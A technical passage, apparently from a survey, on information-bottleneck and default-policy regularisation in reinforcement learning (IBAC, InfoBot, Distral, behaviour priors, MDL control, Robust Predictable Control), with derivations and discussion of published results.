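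How much of the 0.82 nats is information depends on what the encoder does in other states. Suppose there are two equally likely states and the code has one dimension:

| Encoder | Penalty (nats) | I(Z;S) (nats) | Slack (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 in both states, σ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Mean 1 in one state and −1 in the other, σ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Mean 0 in both states, σ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

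In the first row, the code carries no information about the state, so the whole penalty is slack. Training would remove this slack by moving the codes to the prior, which loses no information. In the second row, some slack remains because a distribution with two humps cannot match a normal distribution. A learned prior can reduce the slack, and some methods also let the prior depend on the previous codes.

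A Gaussian encoder can't represent every distribution over codes. Premkumar and Lucioni derive the best encoder for an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This encoder has the same form as the best policy under a penalty on I(S;A), with the prior over codes replacing the marginal action distribution, and it is generally not Gaussian. In their toy example, the input is roughly the square of the code, so a large input has two equally good codes, one positive and one negative, and no single Gaussian fits both. They replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model, a more flexible generative network, and demonstrate it on images rather than in reinforcement learning. A policy with a Gaussian encoder may also reach a worse trade-off between reward and information than one with the best possible encoder.

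A more basic limitation carries over from the penalty on I(S;A). The bound restricts what leaves the encoder but not the computation inside it. A large encoder could use the details of each training maze to recognise it, then pass on only the memorised turn, "left" or "right", which takes at most 1 bit.

### Encoding less and visiting easier states

Let k(s) stand for the KL penalty in state s. Over a whole episode the objective is

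J = E[Σ γ^t (r_t − β k(s_t))]

The network's parameters affect J in two ways. They determine which trajectories the agent follows, and they determine the size of k in each state along the way. Writing P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ and G(τ) for its penalised return, the product rule gives

∇J = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)] + E[∇G(τ)]

The environment's own probabilities do not depend on the parameters, so ∇log P(τ) is the sum of ∇log π(a_t|s_t) over the episode. Once the trajectory is fixed, the rewards do not depend on the parameters either, so only the penalties contribute to ∇G(τ). An action cannot change what happened before it, which leaves

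∇J = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) Σ_{u≥t} γ^u (r_u − β k(s_u))] − β E[Σ_t γ^t ∇k(s_t)]

The part with ∇k, the direct term, changes the encoder so that it encodes less in the states the agent has just visited. The part with ∇log π, the steering term, treats future penalties as negative rewards and makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to states where little encoding is needed. For example, the steering term can make an agent take a long straight corridor to avoid four junctions.

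Two well-known papers, *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) and *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), print the steering term with the wrong sign. Their objectives subtract the penalty, as above, but both papers give the modified reward as r + βk, where the derivation requires r − βk. Lu and colleagues also print the return as a sum of rewards up to step t, when it should run from step t onwards.

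The plus sign seems to come from *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which both papers cite for the update. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to reveal its goal to an observer or to hide it. Their objective adds β times the information, with a positive β for revealing and a negative β for hiding, so a plus sign is correct in both terms. The later papers instead subtract the information as a penalty, with a positive β. They changed the sign of the direct term but left the plus sign in the modified reward.

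The sign matters in the earlier choice between a short route that requires 2.77 nats of information and a longer straight one that requires none. At β = 0.1, the correct modified return is 0.72 for the short route and 0.9 for the straight one. With a plus sign, the short route would score 1.28, and a detour through more junctions would score even higher. The steering term would then push the agent towards states that require more information, while the direct term reduced the information encoded in each of them.

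We can't tell from the printed formula which sign the experiments used. In the text, Goyal and colleagues say the term favours states with high reward and a "low need for encoding goal information", which matches the minus sign. They deliberately use a plus sign in a later stage, where they freeze the trained encoder and give a new policy a bonus for visiting states with a high k, because such states tend to be junctions worth exploring.

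Some methods omit the steering term. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) adds the KL term to the encoder's loss at a constant weight, alongside the losses of the networks that estimate future rewards and costs. The multi-task method Distral instead keeps the penalty in the return and omits the direct term, as Strouse and colleagues point out. Without the steering term, the update is no longer the gradient of the penalised return, and the agent has no incentive to avoid junctions. That may help generalisation, because the agent continues to meet junctions and learn how to handle them.

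### Information Bottleneck Actor Critic

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) proposed the Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC) in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*. The advantage A(s,a) measures how much better an action turned out than predicted by the critic, the network that estimates value.

Alemi and colleagues had designed their bottleneck for labelled data, where the network predicts a label y from an input x. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so Igl and colleagues looked for something that could play the same role. A classifier follows the gradient of log p(y|x), averaged over its training examples. A policy-gradient method follows

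E[A(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]

which is the same expression with the agent's own action as the label and the advantage as a weight. An action with an advantage of 2 counts as much as two ordinary examples, and one with a negative advantage is an example to unlearn.

The derivation of IBAC treats ρ(s)π(a|s)A(s,a), suitably normalised, as the data distribution, where ρ(s) is the discounted distribution of visited states. It holds this data distribution fixed while computing the gradient. Since advantages are often negative, this is not a true probability distribution, and the argument is better read as motivating the loss than as proving that IBAC solves an information-bottleneck problem. IBAC also has no steering term, because holding the distribution fixed treats the visited states as given, although the policy determines them.

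With the noisy code in place, the loss that IBAC minimises is

L = −E[A(s,a) log π(a|z)] + λ_V L_critic − λ_H H + β E[D(p(z|s)‖q(z))]

where L_critic is the critic's squared prediction error, H is an entropy bonus, and λ_V and λ_H are weights. The critic also reads the code instead of the full state, so value estimates have to rely on the same compressed features.

Actor-critic methods commonly add a bonus for the entropy of π(a|s) to keep the policy from settling on one action too early. IBAC instead uses the entropy of π(a|z), averaged over codes, because noise in the code can make the entropy of π(a|s) high even when the decoder is deterministic. Suppose the decoder always turns left for negative codes and right for positive ones, and the noise makes either sign equally likely. Then π(a|s) has an entropy of 1 bit, but the randomness disappears when the noise is turned off. The encoder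 needs no bonus of its own, because the KL penalty already favours noisy codes.

### How noise disrupts training, and selective noise injection

A classifier with a noisy layer trains on a fixed dataset, so a bad draw of the noise affects one update. In reinforcement learning the policy also produces the data. Igl and colleagues identified three ways in which noise inside the network does damage:

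- **Bad data.** An unlucky code can cause an action that ends the episode, and the agent then never sees the rewards that would have followed.
- **Unstable weights on old data.** Their experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with one version of the policy and reuses it for several updates. It weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the action had a probability of 0.9 with one draw of the noise and 0.3 with another, the ratio is 3 or 1/3 even though the network has not changed.
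- **A noisy critic.** The value estimates enter the updates of both the policy and the critic, so noise in them makes both less reliable.

Their remedy, Selective Noise Injection (SNI), turns the noise off wherever it does not serve regularisation. For IBAC this means replacing the sampled code with its mean, z = μ(s). SNI uses the mean code when the agent collects experience and when the critic estimates values. For the policy update it mixes two gradients computed from the same data:

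λ × (gradient with the mean code) + (1 − λ) × (gradient with a noisy code)

The gradient with the mean code has less variance, which matters most early in training, before the network has learned to compensate for the noise. The gradient with the noisy code preserves the regularising effect. On CoinRun, where the combination IBAC-SNI outperformed the earlier methods it was tested against, an equal mixture worked better than λ = 1. For dropout, which also injects noise, λ = 1 worked better. The ratio between old and new probabilities was far less stable with dropout's noise than with IBAC's, which probably explains the difference.

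At λ = 1 there is no longer a bottleneck. The noise never affects an action, so the encoder can set σ = 1 everywhere without reducing the reward. The penalty then reduces to ½ Σ μ², which is an L2 penalty on the activations.

A similar problem affects SNI at any λ, because the bound on I(S;Z) holds for the noisy code but the agent acts on the mean. Suppose the means in two equally likely states are 0.1 and −0.1, with σ = 1. The penalty is 0.005 nats and the noisy code carries almost no information about the state, yet the mean identifies the state perfectly (0.69 nats). When λ is below 1, the decoder also trains on noisy codes, which makes it less likely to depend on such small differences. Even so, the KL penalty reported for an IBAC-SNI agent is not an upper bound on the state information used to choose its actions.

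Designers also have to choose whether to keep the noise after training. Lu and colleagues warn that a noisy encoder may occasionally produce an outlier code and an unsafe action, and suggest reducing the noise at test time. Alemi and colleagues instead averaged their classifier's predictions over 12 draws of the code, which helped at intermediate values of β.

### When the penalty prevents learning

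Suppose there are two equally likely states, one requiring a left turn and the other a right turn, and a correct turn gives a reward of 1. At first the encoder gives both states a mean of 0 and σ = 1. If the decoder already turns left for negative codes and right for positive ones, moving the means to −0.1 and 0.1 raises the share of correct turns from 50% to 54%. The KL divergence from the prior rises by 0.005 nats, so the change improves the objective even at β = 1. If the decoder does not use the code, as an untrained one may not, the same change adds the same penalty without increasing the reward. The penalty then pushes the encoder back to the prior, and the decoder never receives a signal it could learn from.

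Lu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because a good policy needs a meaningful code, but what counts as meaningful depends on the policy. Their solution is annealing, in which training starts with a deterministic encoder and no penalty, and β then rises gradually. By the time the penalty is large, the decoder can already use the code, and the encoder only has to discard information that helps the policy less than it adds to the penalty. They report that annealing allowed much larger values of β than training from scratch. It also produces policies at different levels of compression, from which the experimenter can choose. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same dependence by training the encoder and the policy separately.

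Annealing does not protect against a β that ends up too large. In the extreme case the code collapses, as the encoder gives every state the same distribution of codes, the prior, and the code carries no information. Alemi and colleagues saw this in a classifier of handwritten digits, whose error rose abruptly once β passed about 0.01, when the code carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. Premkumar and Lucioni note that collapse can also happen when the decoder is powerful enough to do without the code. In a policy, the risk is greatest when the decoder also receives the state directly, as it does in InfoBot, where only the goal passes through the bottleneck. If the code collapses there, the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal.

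Choosing β is largely trial and error. Igl and colleagues settled on 0.000001 for a grid world called Multiroom and 0.0001 for CoinRun, while Lu and colleagues used 0.00005 for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and 0.008 for a simulated humanoid. These values are not comparable because they depend on the reward scale and on how each program scales its losses.

An alternative is to fix the amount of information and let β adjust. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, set a budget I_c and update β after every training step:

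β ← max(0, β + α(average KL − I_c))

where α is a step size. When the code exceeds the budget, β rises, and when the code stays below it, β falls. Peng and colleagues applied this to a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real data from imitations, and found that holding to a specific budget was critical for good performance. The rule would work for a policy as well. A budget of 2 nats means the same thing whatever the scale of the rewards, although it still applies to the upper bound and not to the information itself.

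### Estimating the information with another network

Some methods avoid the prior by training a separate network to estimate the mutual information. One such estimator, MINE, learns to tell true pairs of states and codes from shuffled ones. The easier this is, the more information the code carries about the state. Pacelli and Majumdar used MINE to train policies from camera images, with a separate estimator for every time step. Lu and colleagues note that this may not scale to long tasks.

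A further difficulty is that MINE in theory gives a lower bound on mutual information. An agent can reduce this bound without reducing the information, by encoding it in a form that the estimator fails to detect. A lower bound is more useful for information that training should increase. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (2026) penalises information about the input with the usual KL upper bound, and uses a trained estimator's lower bound only to reward information about the future.

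### A narrow layer limits dimensions, not bits

A bottleneck can also be a narrow layer with no noise and no KL penalty. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested this by inserting a fixed projection between the encoder and the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values. The projection multiplies the encoder's D features by a random matrix with orthonormal columns, reducing them to k numbers. The encoder can still learn to put what matters into those k numbers. Todorov and Sabatelli proved that if the best value function is a linear function of the encoder's features with rank r, any k of at least r is enough to represent it.

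In practice k could be very small. On a set of classic control tasks, k = 2 was enough to match the unrestricted agent, but k = 1 was not. On Atari games and simulated robots, where the encoders had 512 and 256 features respectively, performance recovered once k passed a small threshold that varied between tasks. A projection trained jointly with the rest of the agent was less reliable. It did slightly better on the humanoid robot at small k, but performance in the Atari game Phoenix could collapse at larger k.

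These results show that many policies need few dimensions, but they do not show that the policies use little information. A single noiseless number can identify which of 200 training levels the agent is in, which takes 7.6 bits, and two 32-bit numbers can hold up to 64 bits. A noisy layer can be wide and still carry very little information, because the penalty depends on how far the codes stand out from the noise. Dimensions that the policy does not need settle at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where they add nothing to the penalty. The classifier of Alemi and colleagues had a 256-dimensional code and performed best when the KL bound was between about 10 and 100 bits, less than half a bit per dimension.

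Todorov and Sabatelli trained and scored their agents on the same tasks, so their experiments do not test whether a narrow layer reduces overfitting. If a narrow layer does reduce overfitting, it cannot be only because the layer is too small to memorise the training levels.

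## Penalising departures from a default policy

The penalties described so far charge for every use of the state, but a designer may not want to discourage all of them. A walking robot needs its joint angles at every step, wherever it is going. One way to exempt such information is to compare the agent with a default policy that also receives it. The agent acts on the state s and a goal g, such as the location of the exit, while the default policy π₀(a|s) receives only s. The objective becomes

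maximise: E[Σ γ^t (r_t − β D(π(·|s_t,g)‖π₀(·|s_t)))]

Galashov and colleagues call this arrangement information asymmetry. The default policy is a point of comparison and normally takes no actions. It can reproduce any behaviour that depends on the state alone, so the agent is penalised only when the goal changes its behaviour.

### What the penalty limits

The goal-averaged policy is the behaviour an observer would expect from an agent in state s without knowing its goal:

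p(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) π(a|s,g)

As with the marginal action distribution, splitting log(π/π₀) into log(π/p) + log(p/π₀) and averaging over the states and goals the agent meets gives

E[D(π(·|S,G)‖π₀(·|S))] = I(A;G|S) + E[D(p(·|S)‖π₀(·|S))]

The conditional mutual information I(A;G|S) measures how much someone who already knows the state can learn about the goal from the action. The last term cannot be negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on I(A;G|S) and equals it only when the default policy matches the goal-averaged policy in every state the agent visits.

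Suppose an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and the exit is equally likely to be at the end of the left or the right arm. The agent moves up five times to reach the junction, then sideways five times to reach the exit. On the stem it moves up wherever the exit is, so the default policy can do the same and the penalty is zero. At the junction the default policy can only give left and right a probability of one half each, so moving towards the exit incurs a penalty of 1 bit. In either arm, the agent's position already reveals which side the exit is on, so the default policy can also continue towards it and the penalty is zero again. The total penalty is 1 bit however long the stem and arms are.

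The price depends entirely on what the default policy receives:

| The default policy receives | What the penalty limits | Penalty for a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All information in the actions about position and goal | 15 bits |
| Position | Information in the actions about the goal, given the position | 1 bit |
| Position and goal | Nothing | 0 bits |

In the first row, the best default policy is the marginal action distribution, so the penalty is again policy complexity. Half of all moves are up and add 1 bit each. A quarter are left and a quarter are right, and these add 2 bits each. At β = 0.1, the total of 15 bits (10.4 nats) would subtract 1.04 from the reward, more than the 1 the agent earns by reaching the exit. The single bit in the second row subtracts 0.07.

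If the exit is on the left in nine episodes out of ten, and each episode ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm, the junction is equivalent to the earlier example with a common and a rare state. In that case, a large enough β makes the agent always turn left.

The average over goals must use p(g|s), the probability of each goal given the current state. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) derives this for the general case. Goyal and colleagues write the average with p(g), the probability of each goal before the episode starts, which is equal to p(g|s) only if the state gives no information about the goal. In the left arm of the T-maze, averaging with p(g) would give half the weight to an agent that is looking for the right-hand exit and would turn back. An agent correctly walking left would then incur a penalty of 1 bit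 at every step for information its position already supplies. The slip does not affect Goyal and colleagues' experiments, which use a fixed prior over codes and never compute this average.

The penalty does not discourage the agent from using information that the default policy also receives, which limits how much it can reduce overfitting. If the default policy can recognise each training maze from the observation, it can learn the memorised routes too, and the agent can follow them without penalty. A penalty on goal information can discourage overfitting to particular goals, but to discourage memorising mazes, a designer would have to hide from the default policy whatever identifies the maze.

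### Sharing behaviour between tasks

The hidden information can also be the identity of the task. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) gives each of several tasks its own policy and links these policies through a shared default policy, which is not told which task is under way. Each task policy is penalised for departing from the shared one. The shared policy learns by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. The best shared policy is, in each state, a mixture of the task policies weighted by how often each one reaches that state.

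Their two-room example shows that what a default policy can learn depends on its inputs. A corridor connects the rooms, and each task places the goal somewhere different. The default policy, which the tasks share, received the agent's location, previous action and previous reward. In the corridor it learned to keep moving in the same direction, which takes the agent into the other room. It could not have learned this from the location alone, because agents cross the corridor both ways and averaging the two directions produces aimless wandering.

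Distral also adds an entropy bonus to each task policy. Without it, the policy for an easy task may settle early on a nearly deterministic solution, and the shared policy may then pull the other task policies towards that solution before they have found any reward. In the experiments, versions without the bonus learned faster at first but finished with lower scores.

Teh and colleagues tested Distral on three sets of tasks in a first-person 3D environment, with four runs for each hyperparameter setting. On eight mazes and four navigation tasks, it learned faster and scored higher than standard actor-critic agents, including agents trained separately on each task. On eight laser-tag tasks, it did not significantly outperform the separately trained agents. These tasks had less in common, since some used fixed maps, others used generated maps, and some required the agent to jump. The results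 show that sharing a default policy can help an agent learn related tasks, but the agents were scored only on the tasks they trained on, not on new ones.

### Withholding too little or too much

Galashov and colleagues varied the default policy's inputs. They trained simulated bodies, including a four-legged walker and a humanoid, to reach targets, move boxes and collect apples in a maze. Some default policies received only readings of the body's own state, such as joint angles, some also received part of the task information, and some received all of the agent's inputs. Each default policy learned alongside the agent, by distillation from the agent's current behaviour.

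The default policy that sensed only the agent's body gave the largest gain in learning speed on most tasks. A default policy with full information could copy the agent, so the penalty would fall only on how quickly the agent changed. The gains appeared with complicated bodies and sparse rewards, which the agent receives only on reaching a goal. The default policy made little or no difference with simple bodies or with rewards that guide the agent at every step. Each experiment used five random seeds.

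When the four-legged walker, which has eight motors, ran between targets, the KL divergence was low on the way and rose sharply near each target, where the walker had to stop and turn. Its joint angles are enough to predict a running stride but not the direction of the next target. The same pattern appeared in the T-maze.

A default policy that receives no input can still be useful. On 30 first-person tasks with 648 possible actions, Galashov and colleagues trained a default policy that was a single fixed distribution over actions, with about 70% of its probability on moving forward and 10% on moving backward. Agents penalised for departing from it outperformed agents penalised for departing from a uniform distribution. The advantage disappeared with a smaller, hand-picked set of actions, so the learned distribution had mainly helped by favouring actions that were worth trying.

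Tirumala and colleagues call their default policies behaviour priors and show more closely what each choice of inputs produces. In one task, a four-legged "ant" has to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It earns 10 for each part and a further 50 for completing both. Many agents learned the walk and never discovered the reward for moving the box. To see what the default policies had learned, Tirumala and colleagues let them control the ant on their own:

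- With body sensing only, the ant wandered around the area.
- With body sensing and the box's position, it went to the box and pushed it about.
- With body sensing and the targets' positions, it walked from target to target.

The agent learned fastest with the default policy that received the box's position, and more slowly with one that received all the information. But if a new task punished the ant for touching the box, the default policy that walked between targets would probably help more. Designers therefore have to guess what future tasks will have in common before they choose what information to hide from the default policy.

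Hiding too little information from the default policy ties it to the old tasks, so it pulls the agent towards solutions that no longer work. Hiding too much penalises the agent for ordinary competence, as with the 15 bits in the T-maze. When Galashov and colleagues reused default policies on a task that combined moving a box with walking to a target, the policies that matched the task better helped more. A body-only default policy from a box-moving task helped more than one from a walking task, and a box-moving default policy that also received the box's position helped most.

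Whether the default policy has memory also matters. In another of Tirumala and colleagues' tasks, an agent visited targets in an order that partly depended on the last two it had visited. They trained one default policy with memory and one without, then let each act alone in a new task that rewarded a particular sequence of four targets. The default policy with memory averaged a return of 82, and the one without averaged 34. The new sequence was likely under the training pattern, so the test favoured a default policy that had learned that pattern.

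A default policy with the right inputs may still be unable to represent the goal-averaged behaviour. Suppose −1 means a sharp left turn and +1 a sharp right turn, and the default policy is a single Gaussian. At a junction where both turns are equally likely, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on 0, which means driving straight into the wall. The last term in the identity above is then well above zero, so the agent is penalised for more than its use of the goal. On a box-moving task, Tirumala and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 11.35 with a single-Gaussian default policy and 2.64 with one that first draws a latent code and then an action, which lets it represent several distinct choices. They trained a separate agent with each default policy, so differences in the agents' behaviour may also contribute to the gap.

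Reusing a default policy can slow learning, because the penalty for departing from it encourages the agent to copy its faults as well as its skills. In a task that required gathering two boxes, an agent with a single-Gaussian default policy from an earlier task learned more slowly than one without a default policy. Some of the reused default policies came from training runs that had gone badly, and discarding those improved the average result.

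Tirumala and colleagues suggest that relying less on the hidden information may also help the agent with goals it has never encountered. Their transfer experiments do not test this directly, because they measure how quickly an agent learns a new task with the help of an old default policy, not how well a trained policy performs without further training.

### InfoBot in larger mazes

Goyal and colleagues did test finished policies in new environments. The noisy bottleneck in their method, InfoBot, limits only information about the goal, because the decoder also receives the state directly. The bound from the previous section becomes

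I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S) ≤ E[D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z))]

InfoBot's decoder serves as the default policy when it receives a code drawn from the prior, which carries no information about the goal, so InfoBot has no separate default policy.

In the FindObj environments, the agent starts in the middle room of a square of nine connected rooms and has to reach an object in a randomly chosen outer room. It sees a patch of 7 × 7 cells in front of it and receives its relative distance to the object as the goal. Goyal and colleagues trained the agents on FindObjS5, whose rooms are 3 cells wide, and tested them under distribution shift on FindObjS7 and FindObjS10, whose rooms are 5 and 8 cells wide.

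| Agent | Success on FindObjS7 | Success on FindObjS10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic with the goal as input | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's architecture with β = 0 | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

InfoBot differs from the standard agent in two ways: it has an extra encoder with a noisy code, and its training adds a penalty. The middle row shows the architecture without the penalty. The architecture alone did 12 percentage points worse than the standard agent in both tests, and adding the penalty raised its success by 37 points. If the architecture alone had scored 81%, the result would not have been evidence about the effect of limiting information.

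The comparison does not show why the penalty helped. At β = 0 the encoder can shrink its noise without penalty, so setting β above zero both limits goal information and keeps noise in the network during training. Testing an agent with a fixed amount of noise and no penalty would help separate the two effects. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since Goyal and colleagues give no seed counts or error bars for these percentages. They tried five values of β in each environment and reported the one that improved results most, which favours InfoBot over a baseline they did not tune in the same way.

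The trained agents' behaviour suggests a plausible explanation. In FindObj, InfoBot's agent went straight from doorway to doorway through the middle of each room, where it could see whether the object was there. This works in rooms of any size, as long as the field of view is large enough. An agent that steers by its distance to the object has more difficulty in larger mazes, because they include distances it never encountered in training.

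The same explanation fits the MultiRoom environments, where the agent sees only 3 × 3 cells and has to reach the last room in a chain. Goyal and colleagues trained agents on chains of two rooms and tested them on chains of 10 and 12. The InfoBot agent learned to follow the walls and solved nearly all the mazes with 10 small rooms, while the standard agent solved fewer than half.

A third test used the maze game MiniPacMan, which has dead ends and more branching. The agents trained on 6 × 6 mazes and were tested on 11 × 11 mazes, with results averaged over three seeds. InfoBot reached the goal 64% of the time. The closest comparison, an agent that received the same relative distance without a bottleneck, succeeded 15% of the time. The best alternative, an agent with a curiosity bonus, succeeded 47% of the time. This test had no β = 0 version, so the penalty's contribution is less clear than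 in FindObj.

Goyal and colleagues also gave agents their goals as written instructions, such as going to the northernmost tree, and tested them on held-out instructions and held-out maps of the same size. InfoBot scored 0.89 out of 1 on instructions that referred to nearby objects and 0.81 on those that required comparing objects across the map. A standard goal-conditioned method scored 0.57 and 0.59, respectively.

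### Using the penalty to guide exploration

Goyal and colleagues call the places where the agent departs from its default behaviour "decision states". In the T-maze, every cell on the stem lies on the way to both exits, but only the junction is a decision state.

The exploration bonus mentioned earlier, which comes from InfoBot's frozen encoder, rewards a new policy for reaching decision states:

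reward + (β/√c(s)) D(p(z|s,g)‖q(z))

where c(s) is the number of visits to the state so far. The bonus therefore shrinks as a junction becomes familiar, and the agent has less reason to stay there.

The encoder was trained on mazes with two rooms. New policies given its bonus solved 90% of mazes with three rooms, compared with 95% for policies given a bonus based on visit counts alone or on curiosity. In mazes with five rooms, policies solved 85% with InfoBot's bonus, 54% with the curiosity bonus and none with the visit-count bonus. This is evidence that the encoder could recognise junctions in mazes it had not trained on. However, the new policies themselves trained in the larger mazes, so these figures do not measure the same thing as the tests on FindObj.

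### Making the default policy simple

All these methods rely on a person to decide what to hide. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, let the default policy receive everything and penalise it for being complicated. The minimum description length principle recommends the model that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and the data it leaves unexplained. Here the data are the agent's behaviour and the model is the default policy. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), which applies the method to habit and deliberate control, writes the objective as

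maximise: E[return] − λ [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where λ is a weight, L(π₀) is the length of a description of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is the extra length needed to describe the agent's policy once the default is known. The KL penalty supplies the second length.

To measure the first, Moskovitz and colleagues treat the default policy's network weights as random and learn a distribution ν over them. The default policy minimises

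E[D(π(·|s)‖π_w(·|s))] + D(ν‖p)

where π is a trained agent's policy, π_w is the default policy with weights w drawn from ν, and p is a prior that favours weights near zero. A weight lowers the first term only if it helps to predict what trained agents do. Otherwise the second term pushes it towards zero, and an input whose weights all vanish no longer affects the default policy. After few tasks there is little behaviour to predict and the default policy stays simple, but as tasks accumulate it can become more detailed.

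Their first test used a grid of four rooms. In the first phase the goal was always in one of two rooms, and in the second it was in one of the other two. They reset the agent's policy between the phases and kept the default policy. By the end of the first phase, the default policy had come to depend on the agent's position and last move, but not on the goal or the previous reward. It differed most from the agent's policy at the doorways, where the right direction depends on the goal.

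In a second test, the goal signal marked the corner that held the reward in the first phase and the empty corner in the second. The table gives the regret in the second phase, in thousands with standard errors. Regret is the total reward lost during training compared with an optimal agent, so lower is better.

| Default policy | New goal rooms | Reversed goal signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 ± 18 | 88 ± 16 |
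| None, with the agent's own weights penalised | 148 ± 19 | 82 ± 20 |
| Unrestricted | 177 ± 11 | 104 ± 22 |
| Goal hidden by hand | 123 ± 25 | 77 ± 29 |
| Simplified by Minimum Description Length Control | 108 ± 24 | 51 ± 17 |

The unrestricted default policy copied the agent from the first phase and was worse than having no default policy when the goals moved. The simplified default policy had the lowest average regret in both tests, but the standard errors are too large to show that it beats hiding the goal by hand. It did clearly find, without help, the input that a designer would have hidden.

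An experiment with a simulated walking robot gave stronger evidence that a designer need not choose what to hide from the default policy. The robot had to stand, walk or run, with the task changing at random between episodes. The default policy learned to ignore the task's identity and also several velocity readings that Moskovitz and colleagues had not thought to hide. Regret averaged 131,000, compared with 150,000 when they hid only the task's identity and 146,000 with a standard maximum-entropy agent. The standard errors were at most about 5,000. Hiding the same velocity readings by hand recovered only part of the advantage, so simplifying the default policy does more than select its inputs.

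They also trained agents on tasks one after another. In the hardest pole-balancing task, the agent must swing a hanging pole upright and is rewarded only when it succeeds. An agent with an unrestricted default policy did very well if that policy came from an easier version of the swing-up task, but it never learned to swing the pole up if the previous task had been to balance a pole that was already upright. Agents with the simplified default policy avoided this failure, and they did better as they completed more tasks beforehand.

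For these sequential tasks, the algorithm penalises D(π₀‖π) instead of D(π‖π₀), and the bound on I(A;G|S) does not apply to the reversed order. The order may matter little in practice, since Galashov and colleagues found no significant difference when they reversed it on a target-reaching task. Moskovitz and colleagues also proved that the default policy's average excess loss over the best fixed choice in hindsight shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of tasks. The proof assumes that the default policy always gives the optimal action at least some minimum probability and that the tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The result therefore does not cover a new task from a different distribution, such as one that reverses the goal signal.

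## Compressing a sequence of observations by predicting it

A bottleneck with a fixed prior over codes treats each observation as if it were the agent's first. Suppose an agent walks round a circular corridor of 16 cells, one cell per step, and its code identifies the cell it is in. Each code takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so ten observations take 40. But an agent that remembers its last cell and last move can predict its current cell, so only the first observation adds information, and the ten together take 4 bits. If one move in ten takes the agent a cell too far, each later observation adds 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 0.9/0.1 split, and the total is about 8.2 bits.

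Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, removed this waste by replacing the fixed prior with a prediction. In their method, RPC, a network m predicts the next code from the last code and the last action. The agent pays only for the difference between what it encodes and what it could have predicted:

c_t = log φ(z_t|s_t) − log m(z_t|z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where φ(z|s) is the encoder's distribution over codes. They describe this as paying for the bits of an observation and getting a refund on the predictable ones. The first code has no predecessor, so the agent pays for it against a standard normal prior.

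Prediction can greatly reduce the information penalty. A code dimension with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.82 nats from a standard normal prior. If the predictor instead gives a prior with mean 0.9 and the same standard deviation as the code, the divergence falls to 0.02 nats.

### What the agent pays for

Let p(z_t|past) be the true distribution of the next code, given all earlier codes and actions. The average cost then splits in the same way as the penalty under a fixed prior:

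E[c_t] = I(Z_t;S_t|past) + E[D(p(z_t|past)‖m)]

The first term is the new information that the code takes from the current state. The second is the predictor's error, which again makes the penalty an overestimate.

The total penalty covers only the information that flows from states to codes, which is the part that matters for overfitting. Eysenbach and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of codes, which is not quite right because actions affect later states. Suppose an agent ignores its first observation, draws a code from the prior, and turns left if the code is negative and right if it is positive. Its penalty is zero, but its later positions depend on which way it turned, so the two sequences share at least 1 bit. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) had already set out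 a theory of control that penalises information flow in one direction, from states to actions.

### Training with an information budget

RPC trains four networks:

- The encoder reads the state and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a code, usually with 50 dimensions.
- The predictor reads the last code and action and outputs a distribution over the next code.
- The policy reads the code and chooses an action.
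- The critic reads the full state and the action and estimates the return, counting each reward as r_t − βc_{t+1}.

In IBAC, the critic also had to take the code as its input. RPC's critic can take the full observations without loosening the limit on the policy, because the agent does not need a critic when it acts.

The encoder, predictor and policy all maximise the same quantity, Q(s_t,a_t) − βc_t, where Q is the critic's estimate. The predictor therefore gets better at forecasting the codes, while the encoder moves its codes closer to the forecasts. Since Q includes future penalties, the policy also learns to seek out states whose codes are easy to predict. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the form of the best encoder, which with a penalty weight β is

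φ(z|s) ∝ m(z|previous z, previous a) exp(Q(s,z)/β)

This solution has the same form as the best policy under a penalty on I(S;A), with the prediction in place of the marginal action distribution. The agent uses the code it predicted unless the observation indicates that another code has a higher value. RPC's encoder can only approximate this solution because it does not receive the previous code.

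The designer chooses a budget in bits per observation, and the algorithm raises or lowers β to meet it. The update is much like the rule of Peng and colleagues, but it adjusts ln β so that β stays positive. Training starts at β = 0.000001, so the agent can first learn to act with almost no penalty, as it does when designers anneal β by hand.

### Return on a fixed budget

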